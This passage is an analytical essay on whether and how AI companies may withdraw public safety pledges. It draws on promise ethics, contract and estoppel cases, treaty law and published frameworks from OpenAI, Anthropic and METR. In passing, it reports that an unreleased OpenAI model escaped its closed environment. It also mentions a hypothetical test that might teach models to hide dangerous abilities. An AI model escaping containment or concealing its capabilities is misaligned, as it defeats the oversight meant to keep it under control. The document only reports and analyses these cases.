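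An internal body's approval can still be evidence of good faith. It is stronger evidence if the members saw the test results, had time to study them, could refuse and published their reasons. A record of past refusals also helps. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That may be too harsh, since a board can influence a company without publicly overruling it. But outsiders have little reason to give weight to approval from a body that is not known to have ever refused. Even approval from a body that often refuses shows only that the company took the decision seriously. That affects how much blame the company deserves, but it doesn't change whose permission the company needed.

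The table assumes that the company has made a promise and that the candidate has a claim under it or speaks for someone who does.

| Candidate | What it can release | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Nothing directly | None, without a representative |
| A legislature | Perhaps its own public's claims | A law that expressly releases the company, not one that merely sets a lower standard |
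| An attorney general, under charity law | The public's legal claims about a charity's purposes and assets, within limits set by law | A written waiver or settlement. A statement of no objection covers only the transaction it names |
| An attorney general, under consumer law | The state's own legal claims | Settling or dropping the case |
| A consultation or citizens' panel | Nothing, unless the pledge gave it that power | The decision the pledge describes |
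| A user | Her own claim | Informed and free agreement to a change that the terms state clearly |
| An employee | Her own claim | Telling the company that she agrees, not merely staying in the job |
| An investor | Any assurance the company gave that investor | A written waiver |
| A donor | The donor's own complaint about how the charity used the gift | Express agreement to the new use |
| A rival signatory | Its own claim on the other signatories | Telling them that it no longer holds them to the pledge |
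| The company's own board or trust | Nothing, unless the pledge gave it that power | The decision the pledge describes. Any other approval is only evidence of good faith |

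## When a company may withdraw without anyone's release

Maya can stop owing Tom the drive even if he never rings to release her. She might have promised to drive only until the hospital's own car was back on the road, and on Thursday it is. She might have warned him that she would drop out if her shift ran late. Or she might have given no warning, and then had to rush a neighbour with chest pains to a different hospital. Tom has least to complain about when the promise he heard included her reason for withdrawing. A company's case for withdrawing likewise tends to be stronger when it rests on the terms of the pledge than when it rests on reasons that came up later.

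### Pledges that end by their own terms

The companies on the 2023 list intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Such a pledge ends when regulations replace it. A fair test is whether anyone the commitment protected would be worse off on the day the company stopped keeping it.

The list doesn't specify whose regulations count. In the same document, the White House promised to "pursue bipartisan legislation", so the list seems to mean federal law. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, so on that reading the commitments still apply to every company that made them.

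A company might answer that laws in California and the European Union count too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks. Both places also have rules on marking AI-generated images and sound. Together these laws cover much of what the companies promised on testing, security, marking and public reports. But they have no close equivalent to the promises to reward outsiders who find flaws, to research bias and privacy, or to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

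OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have the best argument that regulation now covers them, because they train very large models and have large revenues. Amazon and Microsoft can make the same argument if their own models are large enough. The argument is much weaker for companies such as Inflection, Adobe and IBM, because SB 53's strictest duties fall on developers of the largest models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois don't start until January 2027. So even on the generous reading, the law has replaced only a few commitments for a few companies. Google might be able to show that its promise to publish reports has ended, but it couldn't use SB 53 to justify ending its payments to people who report flaws.

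### Amendment clauses and illusory promises

Suppose Maya had told Tom, "I'll drive your father home, but I may change the plan." If changing the plan could mean staying at home, Tom can't rely on her to do it. Lawyers call this an illusory promise, one whose words leave the speaker free to do as she likes. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, such words are not a promise.

American courts often face this problem when employers ask staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. In *Dumais v. American Golf* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one such scheme because the employer could change the rules whenever it liked. The same year, the Supreme Court of Texas upheld a scheme run by Halliburton, an oilfield services company. Halliburton could also amend its rules, but it had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme, and it couldn't change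 the rules for a dispute it already knew about.

A safety policy with an amendment clause can be read as letting the company revise the details and method of its pledge, but not remove the core without a release or another ground for withdrawing. On that reading, the promise is neither illusory nor permanent. Similarly, Maya could come in a different car, or at half past four instead of four, but she couldn't leave Tom's father in the lobby.

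The middle reading gives some effect both to "commit" and to the right to amend. Applying it means asking what a sensible reader would have taken the pledge's purpose to be on the day the company published it. If a company promised to hold back any model that fails a test for bioweapons knowledge, it can replace the test with a better one. It can probably also relax a pass mark that turned out to be absurdly strict, though it should explain why. It cannot keep the test but drop the promise to hold back models that fail.

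Anthropic wrote something close to this into the part of its February 2026 policy on protections against chemical and biological weapons: "specifics may change, but we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". The policy's general clause on changes has no such limit. It covers who must approve a change, and requires the company to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. A lawyer might infer that Anthropic knew how to protect a core commitment and chose to protect only this one. An ordinary reader is perhaps more likely to take "specifics may change" as describing what revising a safety policy normally involves.

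One well-known case favours the companies. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would find them other jobs if theirs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California held by four votes to three that an employer could end such a policy, which had no fixed end date, even if the stated condition had never occurred. This is more permissive than the middle reading, but the court still required the employer to have kept the policy for a reasonable time, to give reasonable notice and to leave alone any benefits that employees had already earned.

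Timing is therefore a useful second check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In August 2026, when its Astra model was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. The 2025 text called for OpenAI to specify the missing safeguards at that point. If a company in that position deleted the halt requirement instead, it would be changing the rules for a dispute it already knew about.

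### Escape clauses

An escape clause is more specific than a right to amend, because it names the event that allows the company to withdraw. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, suggested one in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under this clause, a company could keep building more capable models past its own safety limit if it believed that the risks from other developers' progress were unacceptably high. It would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". Even then, it would have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

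METR also said the company should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. The company should make clear that the danger was immediate and came partly from its own systems. Few chief executives would want to admit this, so a company would have some reason not to invoke the clause lightly. METR didn't include customers or the general public, which is a gap if the company made its promise to them.

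OpenAI's 2025 clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then lower its own requirements in that area of capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
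- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. Their worry is understandable, because a single careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. If a rival's safeguards rated two out of ten and every other company had OpenAI's clause, each could drop from eight to three and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition would at least stop them from undercutting one another to zero. The first might stop them much earlier, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. OpenAI's announcement was also slightly narrower than the clause, because it mentioned a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework requires only that the rival develop one.

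In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised restraint only in certain situations, rather than promising it generally and listing exceptions. If the company has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

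These clauses differ in what a company must do when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed what a rival did, whereas Anthropic has to delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admitted that it often won't have enough information to know. In a close race with competitors of unknown or mixed quality, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply. Anthropic therefore promised less than a quick reading suggests, though going ahead in such a race would not be a breach, because it published the conditions in advance.

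### Who decides whether the condition has been met

The closure of two old steel mills in Youngstown, Ohio, shows how much can depend on an undefined condition. In the late 1970s, managers at United States Steel told workers that the mills had to make money to stay open, and the workers responded by raising productivity. By 1979 the company was telling them that the mills were profitable again. That November it announced that it would close both, eliminating about 3,500 jobs.

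The workers' union branches sued in *Local 1330 v. United States Steel* (1980). They argued that the company had promised to keep the mills open if they became profitable, and that the workers had relied on this. The trial judge, Thomas Lambros, held that even if there had been such a promise, its condition had never been met. The two sides largely agreed on the figures but not on what counted as profit. The workers used gross margin, which leaves out many fixed costs, and by that measure the mills were comfortably profitable. The company also counted fixed costs and the investment the outdated mills would need. Lambros deferred to the company, writing that the court was "loath to exchange its own view" of profitability for the company's. The federal appeals court upheld his decision on this point.

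A judge may have good reason not to decide how a steel company should calculate its profit. Someone asking whether U.S. Steel kept its word has less reason to accept the company's definition of "profitable", and should ask what the workers would have understood by the word when managers urged them to work harder. The workers could affect output but not the age of the furnaces. If U.S. Steel always meant a profit large enough to pay for new furnaces, it should have told them.

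"Comparable safeguards" and "a significant lead" are at least as open to interpretation as "profitable". An escape clause is much more convincing if the company defined the event beforehand and outsiders can check whether it happened. OpenAI's duty to share information helps with this. If a company merely announces that its condition has been met, the public is in the same position as the steelworkers, but may not even have the figures.

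### Changed circumstances and conflicting duties

A company whose pledge has no clause allowing withdrawal may still argue that things have changed so much that it should no longer keep the pledge. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, separates reasons that can still count against keeping a promise from reasons the promise rules out altogether. If you promise to go on holiday with a friend and are then badly injured, you may cancel without wronging him. A more attractive invitation is a reason of the second kind. If a slight injury wouldn't justify cancelling by itself, and you cancel only because you also have the better invitation, you wrong your friend.

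Companies often have mixed reasons of this kind. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is surely meant to rule out lost revenue as a reason for releasing it. So if a company gives a safety reason for withdrawing, one can ask whether it would still withdraw if doing so earned it nothing.

A company that breaks a promise for a good reason may still owe something to the people it made the promise to. In another of Owens's examples, you have promised a life-saving drug to one group of patients, and then discover that it would save more people in another group. Perhaps you should give it to the larger group, and nobody should blame you if you do. Owens thinks you have still wronged the first group and should ask their forgiveness, whereas you would not have wronged them if a flood had destroyed the drug. A company that drops a safeguard for what it believes is the greater good is like the person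 who reallocates the drug. It should not tell people it had no choice, because it made a choice, possibly the right one, and it owes an explanation and some help to those it let down.

How much a change excuses also depends on whether the company could have seen it coming. Suppose a test that a company promised to run turns out to teach models to hide dangerous abilities. If nobody could have known this, the company should stop the test and find another way to serve the test's purpose. Higher costs are a weaker reason to withdraw. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, merchants who had agreed to ship groundnuts from Sudan to Hamburg argued that the closure freed them from the contract. The House of Lords held that they should have sent the nuts round the Cape of Good Hope, though the voyage was more than twice as long.

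Competition is one of the foreseen changes. METR warned in September 2023 that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and it published its escape clause for that reason. A company that later made a pledge without such a clause has some trouble claiming that the race surprised it, and it probably accepted that risk when it made the pledge.

A company has the weakest case for withdrawing when it helped cause the change. Owens mentions a man who knowingly borrows more than he can repay. He may be right to pay one creditor before another, but he can't use the first debt as an excuse for not paying the second. A company that promised strong security and then didn't hire enough people to provide it can't cite the staff shortage as an excuse. Nor can a company that sped up the race with its own launches treat the speed of the race as outside its control.

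### Handing the lead to less careful rivals

The most serious argument for withdrawing is that a company makes everyone less safe if it alone keeps its pledge. Anthropic has used a version of this argument, but any developer could. At its best, the argument is about protecting the people the pledge was meant to protect, not about profits. The danger they face depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the public gets the same technology with weaker safeguards. The careful company also loses the money, staff and models it needs for safety research, and perhaps its influence over lawmakers. A promisee who understood this would therefore want the company to keep developing AI.

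To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a disaster is 4% if the careful company drops its pledge and stays in front, 6% if it keeps the pledge and a careless rival overtakes it, and 2% if it keeps the pledge and no careless rival overtakes it. Let *q* be the probability that a rival overtakes the company because it kept the pledge. Keeping the pledge then carries a risk of 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 4*q*, per cent, which is more than 4% only if *q* is greater than one half. So the company has to show not only that a careless rival exists, but also that the rival is close behind, likely to take the lead because of the pledge, and considerably more dangerous once it does.

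The best reply is that the company chooses these numbers itself and gains if they favor withdrawal. Most developers think they are the careful one. If two developers each think the other is careless, both will drop their pledges, and the public will be in more danger than if both had kept them. Safety pledges are supposed to help with this problem, but they can't if each company drops its pledge as soon as it doubts the others. A company that is sure its promisees would agree can also put its case to them, and it should ask because their probable agreement doesn't count as consent.

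Events in 2026 give the reply some support. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its closed environment. So a leading developer can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But the pause is weak evidence about *q*, because a company that can stop for weeks might not be able to stop for a year. OpenAI itself described the pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

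The company then tried to get others to act with it. In September its chief executive hinted at a safety pact among rivals, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. In November OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. This may show that acting alone is hard to sustain, or that a company that stops first is in a better position to ask others to follow. Either way, a company could seek an agreement with its rivals before abandoning a pledge, and METR's clause would have required it to try.

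When the argument succeeds, it justifies only as much withdrawal as the danger requires. A company that must continue training to keep up with a reckless rival may not need to release the model to the public, and it does not need to stop publishing test results.

The argument is different if the rival has broken the same pledge. If the trombonist downstairs breaks his promise to Maya and plays at midnight, she may no longer owe him silence, though she still owes it to the other neighbours. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one state can allow others to suspend a treaty, but not the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people. A signatory's breach therefore weakens signatories' claims on one another but has little effect on the public's claims.

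### France's promise to stop testing in the atmosphere

International law has dealt with public promises that nobody accepted and that contain no clause about ending them. Between 1966 and 1974, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above its Pacific territories. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand, which feared the fallout, asked the International Court of Justice to stop the tests. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and didn't appear. In 1974, however, its president and ministers publicly announced several times that the atmospheric tests that summer would be the last.

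In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France had legally bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. France had signed nothing and received nothing in return, and Australia didn't think the statements were firm enough. But a public declaration binds a state that means to be bound by it, even if no other state accepts it or replies. The court also held that France had not kept for itself "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". Since France now had to stop testing, the court saw nothing left to decide. Critics have suspected that it found a promise because this spared it from ruling on whether the tests were legal.

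The precise wording mattered later. In 1995 France announced a new series of tests, this time underground, and New Zealand went back to the court. The court rejected its request because the 1974 case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. France had angered many people, but it hadn't broken that promise.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew on these cases in its Guiding Principles on such declarations. Under Principle 10, a state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that binds it. The factors to consider in judging whether a revocation is arbitrary are any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

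Principle 10 doesn't apply to companies, and a president speaking for a nation has authority that a chief executive lacks. But a safety framework on a company's website is much like France's announcements, because the company addressed it to the world and nobody formally accepted it. Applied to such a framework, Principle 10 would let the company withdraw, but only for a better reason than having changed its mind.

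The requirement that a change be "fundamental" is also strict. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can't normally leave a treaty because of changed circumstances unless the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed what it still had to do. It also can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. In 1997 the same court refused to let Hungary out of a treaty to build dams on the Danube, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. An AI company that says it has learned a great deal since making its pledge faces the same difficulty, particularly if it predicted at the time that it would learn more.

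## What the law of estoppel protects

Contract law will rarely help people who lose out when a company drops a safety pledge. American and English courts generally enforce a promise only if the promisor asked for something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A company that posts a pledge on its website doesn't ask its readers for anything. Promissory estoppel can sometimes help instead, but only if someone relied on the promise.

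Angelico Kirksey needed such a doctrine before American courts had one. In 1840, after her husband died, her brother-in-law wrote that if she came to see him he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved more than sixty miles with her children. He housed her comfortably for two years, then moved her to an uncomfortable house in the woods, and later made her leave. A jury awarded her $200, but Alabama's highest court reversed the award because most of the judges thought he had only promised her a gift.

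Courts were more willing to enforce promises made to churches. When a church collected pledges for a new meetinghouse and began to build, judges often made the donors pay, although the church had given them nothing in exchange. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, the legal scholar Samuel Williston coined the term in 1920 to describe such cases, and section 90 of the Restatement of Contracts developed from them.

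### What a claimant has to prove

Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second), a claimant first needs a promise, which the township of Ypsilanti lacked. But a court can look at conduct as well as words. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a woman in Maine had spent about $200,000 building a house on her parents' land. Her parents had often said that their children would have some of the land one day, and her father helped choose the site and did much of the carpentry. When the family fell out, her parents refused to give her a deed. The trial judge held that their statements were too vague to enforce, since nobody had settled the boundaries. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the judge hadn't considered the parents' conduct. An AI company's vague pledge might likewise become more definite if the company's sales staff helped a customer plan around it.

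The company must also have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise. Section 90 covers reliance by "the promisee or a third person", so a claimant need not prove that the company made the promise to her. The aged mother in Hart's example could bring her own claim if she had turned down a nursing home place because she expected the care, and if the man should have foreseen that she would.

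Reliance on a promise must be actual as well as foreseeable, but it can consist of not doing something. In one of the Restatement's examples, an employer promises a $200 monthly pension to a man who has worked for him for forty years, and the man retires and doesn't look for other work. A customer who would have bought the same model without the pledge hasn't relied on the pledge, even if she liked it.

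Finally, enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. The Restatement's commentary says this may depend on how reasonable and substantial the reliance was, and how formally the promisor made the promise. This element is the least predictable of the four. Even if a claimant proves that she trusted a clear promise and lost money, a judge may still decide that she should have protected herself.

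Section 90 makes an exception for charitable pledges, which can bind the donor even without proof that the charity relied on them. Not every American state has adopted this exception. At first sight, a public safety pledge seems similar to a charitable one. The company promises to do something costly for the public's good without being paid, and it may sign partly because others have, as the fifty parishioners did.

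But a charitable pledge normally has a definite recipient. The church knows how much each parishioner promised, and it can sue a donor or release him from the pledge. A pledge to test models gives nobody a sum of money to collect, and if anyone who benefited could enforce it without having relied on it, almost the whole population could sue. A court could encourage gifts to churches without allowing so many people to sue. The exception would fit much better if an AI company pledged $5 million to an independent testing institute and then refused to pay.

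### Dan Cohen and the two newspapers

In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working for one campaign in the election for governor of Minnesota, offered two newspapers court records about Marlene Johnson, the opposing candidate for lieutenant governor. The records showed she had been convicted of shoplifting twelve years earlier. A reporter from each paper promised to keep Cohen's name secret, and he handed the records over. The editors then overruled their reporters and named him, because they thought the real story was that a political opponent had leaked the records just before the vote. Cohen lost his job the same day.

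A jury awarded Cohen $200,000 for breach of contract. The state's supreme court rejected the contract claim because he and the reporters had not been thinking of a legally binding agreement, even if the papers had a moral commitment to him. It also held at first that the constitutional right to a free press ruled out estoppel. The US Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4. According to American Journalism Review's *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel*, Justice Byron White wrote that the state was merely requiring "those making promises to keep them".

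When the case returned to Minnesota, Cohen kept his $200,000. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1992), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that the reporters' promise was unambiguous and that Cohen had relied on it to his detriment. It then had to decide whether refusing to enforce the promise would be unjust. The newspapers argued that it was unjust to penalise them for printing the whole truth. The court thought they could have told enough of the truth by describing their source as someone close to the opposing candidates. It gave particular weight to the newspapers' own standards. The editors who broke the promise admitted that they had never broken another like it, and other journalists testified that such promises matter a great deal.

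An AI company therefore can't assume that a promise has no legal consequences because it is only a moral one. In AGORA's copy of the text, the Seoul signatories "undertake" to act in line with "voluntary commitments", and the newspapers' promise was voluntary in the same sense. Evidence about what an industry expects of itself could also hurt a company. If its executives have told legislators that developers keep their safety pledges, a claimant will want to cite that testimony.

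Cohen's claim was easier than most claims about AI pledges would be, though. He asked for the promise, received it in person and gave the reporters the records because of it, so it was clear who had relied on the promise and what he would have done without it.

### Defending a claim in England and bringing one in Australia

English courts use the doctrine more cautiously, to stop people from enforcing rights they have led others to think they would not enforce. In *Hughes v Metropolitan Railway Company*, which the House of Lords decided in 1877, a landlord had given his tenant six months from October 22, 1874 to repair some houses in London. In November the tenant, a railway company, asked if he wanted to buy back its lease and proposed to put off the repairs while they discussed it. His solicitors asked the price. The talks failed at the end of December over a price of £3,000, and when the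 original six months ran out in April he tried to take the houses back. The company finished the repairs in June. The Lords held that the six months had started again when the talks ended, so the company was in time. The landlord's conduct had led the company to believe it could wait, and that was enough, even though the Lords didn't think he had set a trap.

Lord Denning, then a trial judge, extended this idea in the *High Trees* case of 1947. A landlord had agreed to reduce the rent on a block of London flats to £1,250 a year while the war kept many of them empty. By early 1945 the flats were full again, and the landlord claimed the full rent from the middle of that year. Denning allowed the claim because the promise covered only the wartime conditions. He added that the landlord could not have collected the rent it had given up during the war. He also noted that courts had "not gone so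 far" as to award damages for breaking such a promise, as quoted in Australian Contract Law's *Central London Property v High Trees*.

In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a wife sued her husband because he had promised her £100 a year and paid her nothing. She had given no consideration for the promise, and the Court of Appeal, with Denning among the judges, refused to let estoppel take the place of consideration. Lord Justice Birkett adopted a phrase from the husband's lawyer, that the doctrine is to be used "as a shield and not as a sword". The decision is still good law in England, according to LawTeacher's *Combe v Combe*, a case note updated in March 2026.

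An English hospital that spent money because of a safety pledge could not recover it through promissory estoppel alone, but it might use the doctrine as a defence. Suppose its supplier had promised to waive the cancellation fee for customers who left because outside testing had stopped. If the hospital left for that reason and the supplier then demanded the fee, the hospital could hold the supplier to the waiver. A promisor can often resume its rights by giving reasonable notice, but the supplier could not charge the fee if the hospital had relied on the waiver and left before receiving notice.

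Australia's highest court has gone further. In late 1983 Waltons, a department store chain, was negotiating to rent a new shop that a couple called the Mahers would build on their land in Nowra, New South Wales. The Mahers had to start almost at once to meet Waltons's deadline. Waltons's solicitor said he believed the company would approve the final terms, and that he would let them know the next day if it objected to any. They heard nothing, so they signed their copy of the agreement, sent it to him and began to knock down a sound building. Waltons was having doubts about its country stores and told its solicitor to "go slow". It knew by December 10 that demolition was under way, but said nothing until January 19, when its solicitor wrote that it would not proceed. By then the Mahers had laid more than half the brickwork.

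In *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd. v. Maher* (1988), the High Court of Australia let the Mahers keep their damages even though there was no contract, because Waltons had never signed. Chief Justice Mason and Justice Wilson held that relying on a promise is not enough by itself. Waltons was liable because it had encouraged the Mahers to believe it would complete the agreement, then kept quiet while it knew they were spending money because of that belief. The two judges wrote that once Waltons knew this, it had to complete the agreement or warn them. Justice Brennan saw no logic in letting someone use estoppel to defend a claim but never to bring one. He thought a court should aim to prevent the loss that the reliance would cause, and should enforce the promise only as far as that requires.

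Australian judges still disagree over how much *Waltons* changed. Silink's *Can Promissory Estoppel be an Independent Source of Rights* quotes one who found "some uncertainty" over whether promissory estoppel can be the sole basis for a claim. *Waltons* would be most useful to a customer whose AI supplier had privately decided to drop a pledge and watched the customer go on spending. But Brennan also required that the person making the promise had led the other party to think it was meant to affect their legal relations. A company would reply that nobody could think this of a pledge with "voluntary" in its heading, and on Brennan's test it might well be right.

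### Four possible claimants

Suppose an American AI company publicly promises, "We will not release a new model until outside experts have tested it", and then abandons that policy without being released from the promise. The promise is clear enough for an estoppel claim, but claimants would have difficulty meeting other requirements.

A hospital that chose the company's model because of the pledge has a fairly good claim. The company should have expected customers to care about testing, and the minutes of the hospital's purchasing committee may show that the pledge decided its choice. Injustice is the hardest element to prove, because the hospital has lawyers and could have asked to put the promise in its contract. An English judge quoted in the High Court of Australia's decision said more generally that people can be expected to know they need a contract to make a promise binding. In many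 supply contracts, the parties also agree that the document contains their whole agreement. The hospital's claim would be stronger if it had asked for a testing clause and the company's salesman had replied that the public pledge made one unnecessary.

The engineer who turned down a better-paid job because a recruiter told her about the pledge will have most trouble proving that she relied on it. People join AI companies for the pay, the colleagues and the work, and a company's lawyer will ask about all of them. ABA Journal's *Promise to Pay for Law School is Enforceable* reports the case of Marjorie Conrad, who left a $45,000-a-year job to study law after a neighbour, Walter Fields, promised to pay for it. She testified that she wouldn't otherwise have felt able to afford it, and Minnesota's Court of Appeals upheld her $87,000 judgment. The engineer needs evidence as direct as that, such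 as an email to the other employer giving the pledge as her reason for declining. She also needs to show a loss. If the AI company paid her more than anyone else had offered, she may have almost nothing to recover, even if her grievance is real.

A legislator who held back a bill because companies had promised to do what it required can say that she relied on the promise by not acting. If the companies had cited the pledge when they lobbied her, they could hardly call her reliance unforeseeable. But she would struggle to show that enforcing the pledge is the only way to avoid injustice, because she can reintroduce the bill and has lost no money of her own. The people who went a year without the law's protection may have lost a good deal, but she can't collect damages for them, and a judge would be reluctant to guess whether the bill would have passed.

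Someone who read about the pledge and felt relieved, but did nothing differently, cannot show actual reliance. Most people held back from nothing because of the pledge, but a patient might have filled in a form to opt out of her clinic's AI system, then decided not to submit it after reading the pledge. That decision counts as reliance, although she would still have to show that she suffered as a result.

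### What the hospital could recover

A judge who enforces a promise under section 90 still has to decide how much to award, and can limit the remedy "as justice requires". In a hypothetical case, a hospital spends $400,000 moving to an AI supplier that has pledged outside testing of its models. The hospital's rules forbid it to use untested models, so when the supplier drops the pledge, the hospital has to leave the supplier. It recovers $150,000 by reselling equipment and reusing some of the work. It had expected the move to gain it $1 million before moving costs.

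Reliance damages would put the hospital back where it was before it trusted the pledge. The hospital spent $400,000 and got $150,000 back, so it would receive $250,000.

Expectation damages would put it where it would have been if the supplier had kept the pledge. It would then have gained $1 million for an outlay of $400,000, and been $600,000 better off. Instead it is $250,000 worse off, so it would receive the difference, $850,000. (If the expected $1 million already allowed for the cost of moving, the figure would be $1.25 million. A hospital that wants to be believed should say which it means.)

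American courts can award either the money someone spent relying on a promise or the benefit they expected from it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a distributor mistakenly tells a man that he has a dealership for a manufacturer's radios, and the man spends $1,150 getting ready. He recovers the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made on his first thirty radios. In a second version, the distributor misleads him deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and makes him buy a dead dealer's stock to help the widow. The manufacturer then owes him the lost profit as well. The hospital would probably recover only $250,000 if the supplier had changed its mind in good faith. It could ask for more with some confidence if the supplier had already decided to drop the pledge when it signed the hospital up.

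If the supplier had announced the change three months earlier, the hospital would have spent only $120,000 by then and could still have recovered $70,000 of it.

| | Announcement after the move | Announcement three months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the move | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Recovered | $150,000 | $70,000 |
| Reliance damages | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Expectation damages | $850,000 | $650,000 |

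The earlier announcement saves $200,000 on either measure of damages. If the court awards reliance damages, that is four-fifths of the supplier's bill, so the supplier has a good reason to announce its decision immediately. The hospital also has to heed the news, because anything it spends on the move afterwards will be hard to describe as reasonable reliance.

### Elon Musk's estoppel claim

The best-known attempt to use estoppel against an AI company is Elon Musk's first lawsuit over OpenAI, filed in February 2024. In the complaint, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), he said he had given OpenAI money and a good deal of time because he relied on its founding promises. He asked the court to enforce those promises or at least order repayment.

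No court ruled on that claim because, Fortune reported, Musk withdrew the suit in June without explanation. Some rulings in the federal case he began that August bear on the same facts. In May 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), the judge held that his emails with the founders were not an express contract but that he might be able to prove one implied by their conduct. Courthouse News quoted her as saying that the statements he relied on for his fraud claim were "actionable non-puffery", which suggests that founding promises can be definite enough to matter in court. But in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked her to reject four claims before trial, none of them estoppel. The jury that found he had sued too late had no reason to consider estoppel. Florida's pending suit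 against OpenAI doesn't depend on it either.

Musk's position was also unusual because he could point to bank transfers. In his first complaint, he sought the return of his own money and a further sum for the damage to the people the founding promises were meant to benefit, whom he identified as the public. The claim for damage to the public would have been much harder to win, because section 90 protects third persons who relied on a promise, and most of the public had not given OpenAI anything or changed their plans.

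### People who benefit without relying

Suppose the owner of a dam promises the people in the valley below that engineers will inspect it every year. A farmer cancels his flood insurance because of the promise. A tenant further down the valley, who has never been able to afford insurance, is glad to hear about the inspections but changes nothing. If the owner secretly stops the inspections and the dam bursts, only the farmer can say that he relied on the promise, even though it protected both of them and the tenant may have needed it more.

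A safety pledge protects most people the way the inspections protected the tenant. If a company tests a model and finds that it would help someone make a biological weapon, people benefit without having to buy anything, change jobs or read the pledge. Estoppel fits this poorly because it compensates people for what they did in response to a promise, which favours those who had a choice to make and kept a record of making it.

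Other areas of law may cover some of what estoppel does not. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary" (2023)*, a law firm's note published four days after the first White House pledge, argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the commitments. The commission would not need a customer who had spent money in reliance on them. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that voluntary commitments can become industry best practice, which courts may then use to judge whether a company was negligent. An injured person could bring a negligence claim without having heard of the promise. But she would generally have to wait until the harm had happened, and she would be suing the company for carelessness rather than for breaking its promise.

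She can have a moral claim without having relied on the promise. On Scanlon's account, she is a promisee if she told the owner she was worried and he promised the inspections to reassure her, even though she did nothing afterwards. Owens and Shiffrin wouldn't require reliance either. The owner wrongs her as soon as he stops the inspections without her consent or a good excuse, even if the dam is still standing and she has no loss to show a court.

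## What notice a withdrawal requires

The owner of the dam could at least have told people in the valley that the inspections were about to stop. The farmer could then have taken out flood insurance again. The tenant still couldn't have afforded any, but she could have asked the council to send its own engineers. If the owner was selling building plots below the dam, buyers would have stopped paying extra for inspections that were no longer happening.

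When a company drops a safety pledge, giving notice lets people who relied on the pledge adjust and lets others object or step in. It also stops the company from profiting from people's belief that the pledge still holds when it knows otherwise. Notice doesn't release the company from the pledge. A company with no right to withdraw should still give notice, because the people it is about to let down will lose more without it.

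### What to say, and when

People who rely on a promise can adjust to its withdrawal only if they know what will stop and on what date. If a hospital's supplier announces that it has "refreshed its approach to external assurance", the hospital can't tell whether to look for another supplier. It needs to see the old wording beside the new and to know whether anything will replace the tests it relied on.

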